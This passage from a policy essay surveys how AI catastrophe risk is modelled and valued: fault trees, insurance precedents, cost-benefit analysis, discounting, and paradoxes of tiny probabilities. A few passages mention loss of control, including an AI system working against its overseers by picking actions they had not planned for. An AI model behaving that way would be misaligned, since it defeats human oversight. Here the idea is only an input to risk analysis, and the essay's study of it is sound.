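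The attacker's steps can be correlated too. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose that an attack requires five steps and that AI gives an attacker a 30 percent chance at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.24 percent of the time. Now suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the AI is strong and succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, and a 75 percent chance that it is weak and succeeds at each step 10 percent of the time. The average chance at each step is still 30 percent, but the attack succeeds almost 15 percent of the time, about sixty times as often.

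Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, address part of this problem with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one event depends on others. They link the steps of a cyberattack to an AI model's scores on hacking tests, so a high score can raise the chance of success at several steps at once. They then estimate yearly losses from attackers who have today's best AI and from attackers whose AI gets top scores on the tests.

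### What carries over from nuclear power and aviation

AI researchers can use the same trees and methods for combining probabilities, but they lack much of what makes the results trustworthy in older industries. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and test its components separately. There is no such list for a general-purpose AI system, because people use it for almost anything. Developers also can't take it apart into components with known failure rates.

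Nuclear and aviation regulators also don't rely on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed combine probability estimates with pass-or-fail tests. For example, an airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. When the US Navy certifies that its submarines will stay watertight, it accepts only evidence that inspectors can verify, which rules out probability estimates.

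A test like this would be especially valuable for loss of control, since regulators could apply it without settling the dispute over probabilities. But AI developers can't work out from a system's design how it will behave, as aircraft engineers can with a plane, because they train the system instead of designing its inner workings. A system that behaves well in testing also may not behave well elsewhere. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove. Until such systems exist, regulators have to rely more heavily on probability estimates for AI than they do for aircraft, with much weaker data.

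*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which is based on a workshop of 22 experts, describes several unsolved problems. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Correcting this is laborious because a model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Researchers also can't check the models' results against outcomes, the way they can check a flood model against flood records. They can check some of a model's assumptions, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers in a controlled trial.

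Loss of control is harder to model than misuse because researchers have even fewer comparable cases. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for several risk factors into an overall score. In contained simulations, this score had a correlation of 0.57 with failures, so it accounts for about a third of the variation if the relationship is linear. The score is useful for comparing AI models, but it measures how close a system is to dangerous conditions, not how likely a catastrophe is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also breaks the danger into factors, but does not specify how they combine, because a numerical version would need more precise definitions and more evidence.

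### Dark speculation

All these models need scenarios as input. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for producing them, which aims to imagine more of the possible catastrophes before they happen. It distinguishes catastrophes that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet.

Narrators first write a detailed scenario that covers who acts, in what order, and where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine these estimates with those for observed events, publish the result and order another scenario.

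The underlying model has two parts. Losses drift and fluctuate a little all the time, and occasionally they jump by a large amount. The jumps come at random, so a long quiet period doesn't make the next one more or less likely. Carpenter and colleagues set the small movements aside and estimate the jumps:

Expected yearly loss = the sum of (yearly frequency × average loss) over all observed and imagined catastrophes

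With invented numbers:

| Catastrophe | Yearly frequency | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack (observed) | 2 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| AI-assisted attack on power grids (imagined) | 1 in 100 | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| Worldwide loss of control (imagined) | 1 in 10,000 | $50 trillion | $5 billion |

The total is $9 billion a year, but an analyst who used only past events would count $2 billion. The total is also a poor guide to a typical year, which would cost about $2 billion. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely yearly losses vary, would be about $500 billion, nearly all of it from the last row.

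The formula works only if the loss in every row is finite. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, in which case any frequency above zero would make the total infinite. Carpenter and colleagues assume finite average losses and warn that imagining a horrific result should not automatically lead to the strictest regulation.

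### Why narrators and underwriters should work apart

If narrators also set the frequencies, one frightening story could inflate their estimates and push the total past the level where a regulator would ban or delay AI. Independent underwriters can read the same story sceptically and give it a frequency close to zero.

The benefit depends on how accurate the underwriters' estimates are. *Dark Speculation* assumes that their errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. The opposite seems at least as likely, because underwriters learn from past claims and have the fewest from the largest disasters. If the underwriters are as anxious as the narrators, a planner who had never heard the story could have a better estimate than one who had. Carpenter and colleagues accept this, and expect such false alarms to be more common in the early rounds. They also assume that errors in the estimated losses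 average to zero, which nobody can check until a catastrophe happens.

### The terrorism-insurance precedent

The US government already runs part of this process for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the programme that Congress created in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover. After an attack, they pay losses up to a threshold, and the federal government pays most of the rest. If total insured losses stay below limits set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later premiums.

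Since 2016 the Treasury has also run a yearly "data call", in which insurers estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost them. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 percent respond. The scenarios are very specific. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the instructions include the wind speed and direction. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Modelled losses for an attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion.

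Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit want the government to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI catastrophe could spread around the world and set off further disasters, and the current exercise covers neither possibility. They argue that much of the damage would still resemble losses that insurers already estimate, whether or not AI caused it. They also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market.

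The market's recovery doesn't show that insurers learned to price extreme losses, because the government agreed to carry most of them. The data call also collects mainly loss estimates, whereas dark speculation requires frequencies as well, so the precedent supports only the loss half of the formula. This matters for the claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears. Evidence of a low frequency would calm them, but publishing a large loss figure without a frequency estimate could increase alarm.

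Loss estimates would still be useful. Unlike the UK register's capped impact scores, an estimate in dollars or deaths could show how much worse one extreme scenario is than another. Officials could then combine it with several assumed frequencies, including the low ones that sceptics prefer. This work would cost a few million dollars a year, which would be reasonable even for a government that thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely.

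### Where scenario estimates break down

A total built from scenarios leaves out any that nobody imagined. Experts at the workshop thought many AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds, though this holds only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention but not that a system is safe. *Dark Speculation* adds that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the rest.

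An attacker, unlike a pump, may change its behaviour after engineers draw a fault tree. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers use what they learn from 100 failed attempts to design the next one. A model that treats every attempt as identical will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. An AI system working against its overseers could cause a similar problem by choosing actions they had not planned for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although fewer people could then find mistakes in them.

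Insurance prices are also limited because no insurer can lose more than it owns. Insurers also need losses to be largely independent, so that premiums from many customers can cover the losses of a few. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies reliance on a few widely used AI models as the clearest new problem, since one faulty model could cause losses for many customers at once.

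*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, a twelfth of the modelled loss from the nuclear attack. The United States divides the cost of nuclear accidents into layers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Ordinary insurers cover about $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. A similar scheme could work for a large AI accident, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

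A low premium is therefore no evidence that the extreme risk is low, since the insurer may not be liable for it. Loss estimates in a data call don't have this flaw, because insurers can estimate damage they would never have to pay for. But insurers also lose nothing if such an estimate is wrong, which weakens the argument that underwriters are reliable because they have money at stake.

A long calculation can look more exact than its inputs. If all five probabilities in the misuse chain were twice as high, the risk would be 1 in 1,250 a year. If all five were half as high, it would be about 1 in 1.3 million. These results differ by a factor of about a thousand, yet few people could tell a 5 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one without extensive testing. Adding steps can make this problem worse, and Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether the available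 data justify very detailed models.

Risk models are more reliable for comparing safeguards than for estimating total losses. Two models may give very different losses but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most harm. These comparisons can still be wrong if the models ignore correlation between safeguard failures. In the misuse chain, halving the refusal failure rate appears to halve the risk, but the risk hardly changes if the improvement stops only clumsy requests that monitoring would have caught anyway.

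## How cost-benefit analysis values a catastrophe

Once planners have estimated the risk, they can use cost-benefit analysis to work out how much a precaution is worth. They put a money value on the harm it would prevent, multiply by the reduction in probability and compare the result with the cost. The values that US agencies already use for road safety can justify a lot of spending against extinction, even without counting the interests of distant generations.

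### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled to one expected death avoided. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $14.2 million. This figure is not the value of any particular person's life.

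Economists find out what people would pay by asking them or by watching what they do. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The current US figure for transport is $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, according to the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026. For a country of 340 million people, removing a 0.1 percent risk that everyone dies is then worth:

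340,000,000 × 0.001 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.8 trillion

That is about 16 percent of a year's US output. The value of a life is also uncertain, but less so than the probability of extinction. In 2021 the department's range ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million, a factor of about 2.4, whereas experts and superforecasters differ on that probability by a factor of eight or more.

The calculation is limited when applied to AI because it extrapolates from people's choices about very small risks. Paying $14,200 per person to remove a 0.1 percent risk is conceivable, but at the same rate, removing a 10 percent risk would be worth $1.42 million per person, which most people could never pay. The standard figure therefore fits the view that the probability of catastrophe is low better than it fits MIRI's view that it is high.

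It also counts only deaths. If people permanently lost control of AI systems but survived, this method would value the loss at zero unless analysts added a separate estimate for it. It omits deaths abroad and the lives of future generations too.

### Break-even analysis

When analysts can't estimate how much a policy would reduce a risk, they can work backwards from its cost to the smallest reduction that would justify it. This is called break-even analysis. For a policy that costs $10 billion:

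$10 billion ÷ (340,000,000 × $14.2 million) ≈ 2.1 in a million

The policy is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least that much, which is equivalent to preventing about 700 expected deaths. The 2022 tournament forecasts below show how demanding this threshold is. They are for AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, which is close enough to everyone dying for this purpose.

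| Forecast | Risk | Share of the risk that the policy must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 1 in a million | More than all of it |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 200 in a million | 1% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 300 in a million | 0.7% |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 11,000 in a million | 0.02% |

A policy that worked only until 2030 would fail the cost-benefit test under the superforecasters' estimates. A policy with lasting effects would pass under either group's estimates if it removed even 1 percent of the risk by 2050.

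The test is weak because nobody can measure a change of 2 in a million. A safety rule might lower the risk by that much, do nothing, or raise it slightly by moving development to less careful companies. The threshold is so low that almost any measure with a believable benefit will pass, which makes the test a poor way to choose between measures. To choose, officials need evidence about how well each one works, such as trials showing how often a safeguard stops a dangerous request.

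### Shulman and Thornley's case from present lives

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates, they put the chance of one from these three sources at 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over the next decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over that decade would then be about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

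They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that the package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total. Since at least five in nine people would die in such an event, each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points. They then choose values that make the package look worse, with only $7 million per life, a discount rate of 7 percent a year, and no benefit until the end of the decade:

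330,000,000 × 0.00055 = 181,500 expected deaths avoided  
181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion  
$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and it would pass even if future generations counted for nothing, because about 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. If the package reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the cost. They also prefer the cost-benefit argument because voters would reject one based on all possible future people, which could require extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

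The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world that fit our evidence, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The figure may be right, but it rests on a judgement about plausibility, not a measurement. The result also depends on how one values life. When they use $100,000 per year of healthy life, a common type of threshold in medicine, the benefit falls to $412 billion, barely above the cost. With the older threshold of $50,000, which they consider badly out of date, the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test.

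The argument is also less about AI than its headline suggests. Pandemic measures make up roughly $300 billion of the itemised costs, and AI measures make up to $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley point out that the pandemic measures could pay for themselves by preventing disasters on the scale of Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No past AI disaster provides similar support for the AI measures. But even under Shulman and Thornley's harshest assumptions, spending $10 billion on the AI measures would break even if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 15 in a million, so someone who rejects the full package could still accept its AI component.

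Some measures that are too expensive for one country would be worthwhile for several. If a measure cost $1 trillion and had the same effect as the package, the cost would exceed the benefit to the United States if it paid alone, but a group of countries could share the cost so that each gained more than it paid.

### How much Jones's model would spend

The economist Charles Jones asks how large the total budget should be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he models a typical American who can either consume income or spend some of it on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. Spending should rise until one more dollar of safety is worth no more than the consumption it replaces. The main version makes these assumptions:

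- The risk is 1 percent, and it arrives after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending a full year of GDP would remove half of that half.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best budget in this version is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. The budget falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to zero if it is 0.1 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The average budget was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

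In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones concluded that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. He compared this with Covid-19, when the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. He conceded that nobody showed 4 percent was the right amount.

The main result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own value of life. Using its figure of $85,000 for GDP per person:

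Cost: 15.8% × $85,000 × 10 years ≈ $134,000 per person  
Benefit: 0.33% × $10 million ≈ $33,000 per person

The model appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how much risk the money removes, but only one year when calculating what people give up. If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar spent in the main version buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget is zero. The initial risk would have to exceed about 2.4 percent before any spending paid off. The simulations use the same model, so their average budget of 8.1 percent is probably much too high.

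This correction doesn't show that safety spending is wasteful, because Jones assumes that spending does very little to reduce risk. In the model, spending a year of US output, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. The first dollars achieve more than later ones, so $10 billion would lower it by about 1.1 in a million, around half of what is needed to break even. If the first few billion dollars of research are at least twice as effective as Jones assumes, they would break even. That seems quite possible if the money goes to the most promising projects, but it has to be argued for each one. Jones's work therefore gives good reason to study how effective safety spending is, but much weaker support for spending several percent of GDP on it.

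### What delay would cost

Slowing AI down has a different drawback, because people would wait longer for whatever benefits it brings. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for those benefits. He assumes that AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and in some versions also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking in his model.

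| How fast extra income loses its value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (risk aversion of about 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Very fast (3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The first column shows that the acceptable risk depends heavily on the value of extra wealth. Someone who already lives comfortably gains little from becoming ten times richer and would lose everything by dying. In the lower two rows, even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 or 2.6 percent. Longer life justifies more risk because it doesn't lose value in the same way. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are measured in the same units, so people can reasonably accept some risk of extinction in exchange for a lower death rate.

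These limits are high, but they apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. Governments more often choose between using it now and using it later, when it may be safer. Jones's assumptions allow a rough estimate for that choice. If AI would halve a death rate of 1 percent a year, each year of delay costs the United States:

340,000,000 × 0.5% = 1.7 million deaths

If every death counts equally, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by half a percentage point to break even, about 2,400 times the reduction that a $10 billion policy needs. This probably overstates the reduction a delay needs, because most of the 1.7 million deaths would be among old people with fewer years to lose, a pause on the most powerful systems need not stop medical research that uses weaker ones, and halving the death rate is a very optimistic assumption. Still, a research budget can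 be worthwhile at a level of risk that would not justify a pause.

Jones left out the option of waiting for safer AI, though he noted that waiting could be best. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post that extends his model, includes pauses. After an August 2025 correction to its code, pausing was the best choice in some cases where it had not been in the original results.

People may also disagree about delay because their circumstances differ. In Jones's model, poorer people gain more from growth and are more willing to take risks for it. A pause that makes sense for Americans might not make sense for people in a much poorer country, who would still be affected by it.

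### Discounting

Analysts give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones, partly because people prefer to have things sooner and partly because money invested today will grow. With a yearly discount rate r, a harm H that occurs in t years counts as:

H ÷ (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 7 percent, $1 trillion of harm in 50 years counts as about $34 billion today. At 2 percent it counts as $372 billion, eleven times as much. The choice of rate therefore matters a great deal for slow problems such as climate change, but much less for a catastrophe that may be only a decade away.

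| Years until the harm | Weight at 7% | Weight at 3% | Weight at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 74% | 82% |
| 25 | 18% | 48% | 61% |
| 50 | 3.4% | 23% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 5% | 14% |

To justify its cost, a $10 billion policy would have to cut the risk of a catastrophe ten years away by 4.1 in a million at a 7 percent discount rate, or 2.5 in a million at 2 percent. For a catastrophe 50 years away, the threshold is still only 61 in a million at the highest rate, 7 percent. These figures hold the value of a life constant. The Department of Transportation raises the value it uses as real incomes grow, and doing the same here would offset some of the discounting.

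Lower discount rates don't always favour caution about AI, although people who want more caution often want lower rates. In Jones's 2023 model, placing more weight on the future reduces the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, because more is at stake, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives, in one case from about 30 to 91 percent. That extreme figure depends on a fixed birth rate, which lets the population keep growing as people live longer, but Jones finds that the acceptable risk also rises in a simpler example without endless growth.

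### Circular A-4 and its reversal

US agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) guidance on regulatory analysis. The 2003 version sets these rates at 3 and 7 percent. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a single default rate of 2 percent and allowed rates to decline to 1.1 percent for the very long run, according to the National Law Review. OMB (2023) derived the 2 percent rate from the average return on US government bonds over 30 years, which was 1.7 percent after inflation, and added 0.3 percentage points to match a different measure of inflation.

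Not all economists welcomed the change. Blomquist's *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* describes reviewers who had warned against relying on a single rate. The new version applied to proposed rules for less than a year, starting in March 2024. In January 2025 the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* ordered OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 text. OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

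For AI, the change in discount rates makes only a modest difference. Moving from 2 to 7 percent cuts the weight of a harm ten years away by about 38 percent, and moving from 2 to 3 percent cuts it by about 9 percent. The omissions in the restored 2003 text matter more. The text acknowledges that scientists may sometimes be too uncertain to give probabilities, and says that agencies might then present "results from a range of plausible scenarios". Farber found in 2022 that it gives no guidance on how to develop those scenarios or what to do with the results.

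An agency that followed this advice for AI could describe both a loss of control and a harmless future, then decide however it liked. It could also leave out the loss of control as implausible. The guidance also advises agencies to consider further research before making a rule if uncertainty strongly affects the result. That is sensible if the research will be finished before the danger arrives, but there may not be enough time for that with AI. Farber suggests adding language from US rules on environmental impact statements, which many agencies already know, and formal methods for making decisions without agreed probabilities.

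### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A more fundamental objection is that catastrophes can make the calculation break down. The economist Martin Weitzman set out this objection, which he called the dismal theorem, in a 2009 paper on climate change. The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse, giving the distribution a "fat tail". Weitzman argued that this happens naturally when people have to learn how variable the future is from limited data. The second is that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero.

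A simplified example shows how the two assumptions interact. Suppose that an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves, and that there is a 1 percent chance of one halving. The expected value of an extra dollar in these bad futures depends on how quickly further halvings become less likely:

Each a tenth as likely as the last: 1% × 4 + 0.1% × 16 + 0.01% × 64 + … ≈ 0.07  
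Each half as likely as the last: 1% × 4 + 0.5% × 16 + 0.25% × 64 + … grows without limit

In the second case, people today should give up almost everything they own to pass one more dollar to the future. No government could follow that advice, and cost-benefit analysis would not help it choose among policies. Weitzman did not think societies should spend without limit. He accepted that analysts have to put some bound on the loss, using something like a value of a statistical life for civilisation. But he warned that the result could then depend mainly on that bound, which nobody knows.

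William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the loss is unlimited as consumption nears zero. He added that the second assumption implies people would pay an unlimited amount to avoid even a minute chance of ruin, whereas societies live with small risks such as asteroid impacts without spending everything on them. Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that placing an unlimited value on an extra dollar makes little sense. If that value has any upper limit, the expected value is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

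Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions rather than from catastrophe itself. The AI calculations in this section are already bounded at about $4.8 quadrillion, the value assigned to the deaths of all 340 million Americans. But Weitzman's warning about the bound still applies. Adding a value for the loss of civilisation or for permanent loss of control could raise the total many times over, and analysts would have no wages or surveys from which to derive that value.

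### Whether the method or its use is at fault

Most of the neglect of extinction risk within the next few decades comes from how governments use cost-benefit analysis. The method can give this risk substantial weight without using low discount rates or counting future generations, but only if someone applies it. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) found no public regulatory analysis that tried to calculate the value of regulating hostile or misaligned AI.

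Cost-benefit analysis can miss a new danger partly because Circular A-4 covers only official rulemaking. An agency analyses a rule after deciding to propose one, and Phillips-Robins reports that Congress explicitly requires about a third of rules, while most of the others are routine updates of older ones. A new danger can therefore go unexamined because no agency has a reason to start an analysis.

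The Supreme Court has also allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances, according to Phillips-Robins. This saves effort and changes little when the risk is a local accident, but treating a 1 in 100,000 chance that every American dies as zero would leave out an expected loss of about $48 billion and break the agencies' own rule for valuing lives. Phillips-Robins recommends that agencies stop ignoring risks merely because they fall below an arbitrary threshold, and that they report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work.

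Cost-benefit analysis is more clearly at fault when it values a loss of control over AI that doesn't cause mass death, because it has no accepted price for what people would lose. It also can't supply missing evidence about whether a safety measure works, and an analyst can often get the answer they want by choosing a convenient guess. For this reason, Phillips-Robins, who defends numerical analysis even under great uncertainty, would require a written justification alongside the numbers when they depend on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. An agency could reject an AI safety measure without neglecting the risk if it published a break-even figure for the measure, then looked for evidence that the measure could achieve it and found none.

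## Expected value and the objection from tiny probabilities

The cost-benefit calculations above mostly counted people who are alive now. Some philosophers think this leaves out nearly everything at stake, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. If those lives count, expected value can favour spending heavily to prevent an extraordinarily unlikely catastrophe. Critics take this as a sign that the method fails, and some suspect that the case for worrying about AI depends on the same reasoning.

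### Astronomical stakes

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up technological development. The group of galaxies around our own contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second that it delays settling them. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a minute share of the lives they could support, while extinction wastes all of them. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

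In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he applied the same reasoning to a much smaller future. Suppose that humanity never leaves Earth, and that a billion people live here at any one time for another billion years. If each of them lives for 100 years, that makes 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by one-millionth of one percentage point is then worth:

10^16 lives × 10^−8 = 10^8, or 100 million lives

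By this calculation, a programme certain to save a million people would be worth one hundredth as much as a reduction in risk too small to detect.

The calculation assumes that possible people matter as much as existing ones, and that ten times as many good lives are ten times as valuable. Cremer and Kemp object that few people hold the moral views behind it. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Only some consequentialists would add up lives in this way. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may still be correct.

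Bostrom also considered what follows if only people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter. Sudden extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people alive in 2003. He considered this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override every other goal. He added that the stakes could become astronomical again if some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from settling space.

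### Pascal's mugging

Even someone who accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions may hesitate to let such small probabilities decide what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named this worry in *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people that takes only a few symbols to write but far exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but multiplying that number by any nonzero probability a person could reasonably give his threat still produces an enormous expected loss.

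Yudkowsky would not pay, but he could not state a rule that explained why. He was partly worried about AI, since a system that strictly followed expected value might give such a threat more weight than the fate of the Earth.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the story with a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange, and Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he will deliver:

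10^18 happy days ÷ 10^16 = 100 happy days

Pascal would be giving up one day for an expected 100. He finds no mistake in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that the possibilities cancel out, because paying the stranger could just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Another reader answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, and with so many lives at stake, even the slightest imbalance is enough to favor paying.

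A better reply is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows. In Bostrom's story, while the mugger is still offering money, Pascal puts the chance that he would bring 100 livres at 1 in 1,000, but the chance that he would bring 20,000 much lower. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the prize rose, a bigger promise would never be more tempting, but it is hard to show that this always happens. Yudkowsky pointed out that some standard formal methods give higher probabilities to hypotheses with short descriptions, and a short description can specify a gigantic number.

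Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the problem that is closer to real policy, in which the mugger relies on research papers instead of claims about magic. Pascal checks the papers online and agrees that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, long enough for some ten quadrillion people to live on it. Anyone who thinks Pascal was foolish to give up his wallet has to explain why a government would be wise to pay for a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction.

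### Fanaticism and the devil's offers

Pascal pays the mugger because he accepts what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough gain is better than a certain modest gain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) proved in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every alternative to fanaticism also has an unwelcome consequence.

In one example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working. He then repeats the offer. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

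| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every swap looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness** means accepting that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas use this word for almost exactly what others call fanaticism.
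- **Timidity** means refusing some swap along the way. At that point, no number of extra years, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in probability.
- **Non-transitivity** means holding that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. Someone who also prefers the first ticket to the last will find every ticket worse than some other one.

Timidity sounds like common sense, and its most natural defence is that value has an upper limit. Once life is nearly as good as it could be, more years add almost nothing. But if total value has a limit, the best choice today can depend on events that nobody can influence. If enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies, the total might be close to its limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly matter.

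Recklessness also has drawbacks. A reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward, so they would have to take seriously every religion or theory that promises an infinite one.

The paradox also applies to losses, which are the concern of catastrophe planning. A planner who is reckless about losses would accept a terrible but limited harm for certain rather than run a minute risk of a sufficiently greater one. Setting a limit on how bad things can get avoids this, but such a limit is especially hard to defend. Beckstead and Thomas note that an extra year of suffering does not seem to matter less when there have already been many. Capping harm, as the UK register does with its impact scores, may be convenient, but it cannot be justified as an obvious feature of value.

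Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that people can stop using the theory when it leads to paradox. He thinks it fails when values are huge, and humans have managed without it for most of their history. This is a reasonable way to treat the mugger. It is less helpful to a finance ministry because it does not specify how large a value has to be before the theory fails, so officials could abandon the theory whenever following it would be expensive.

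### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A more precise way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. Beckstead and Thomas find several problems with the proposal.

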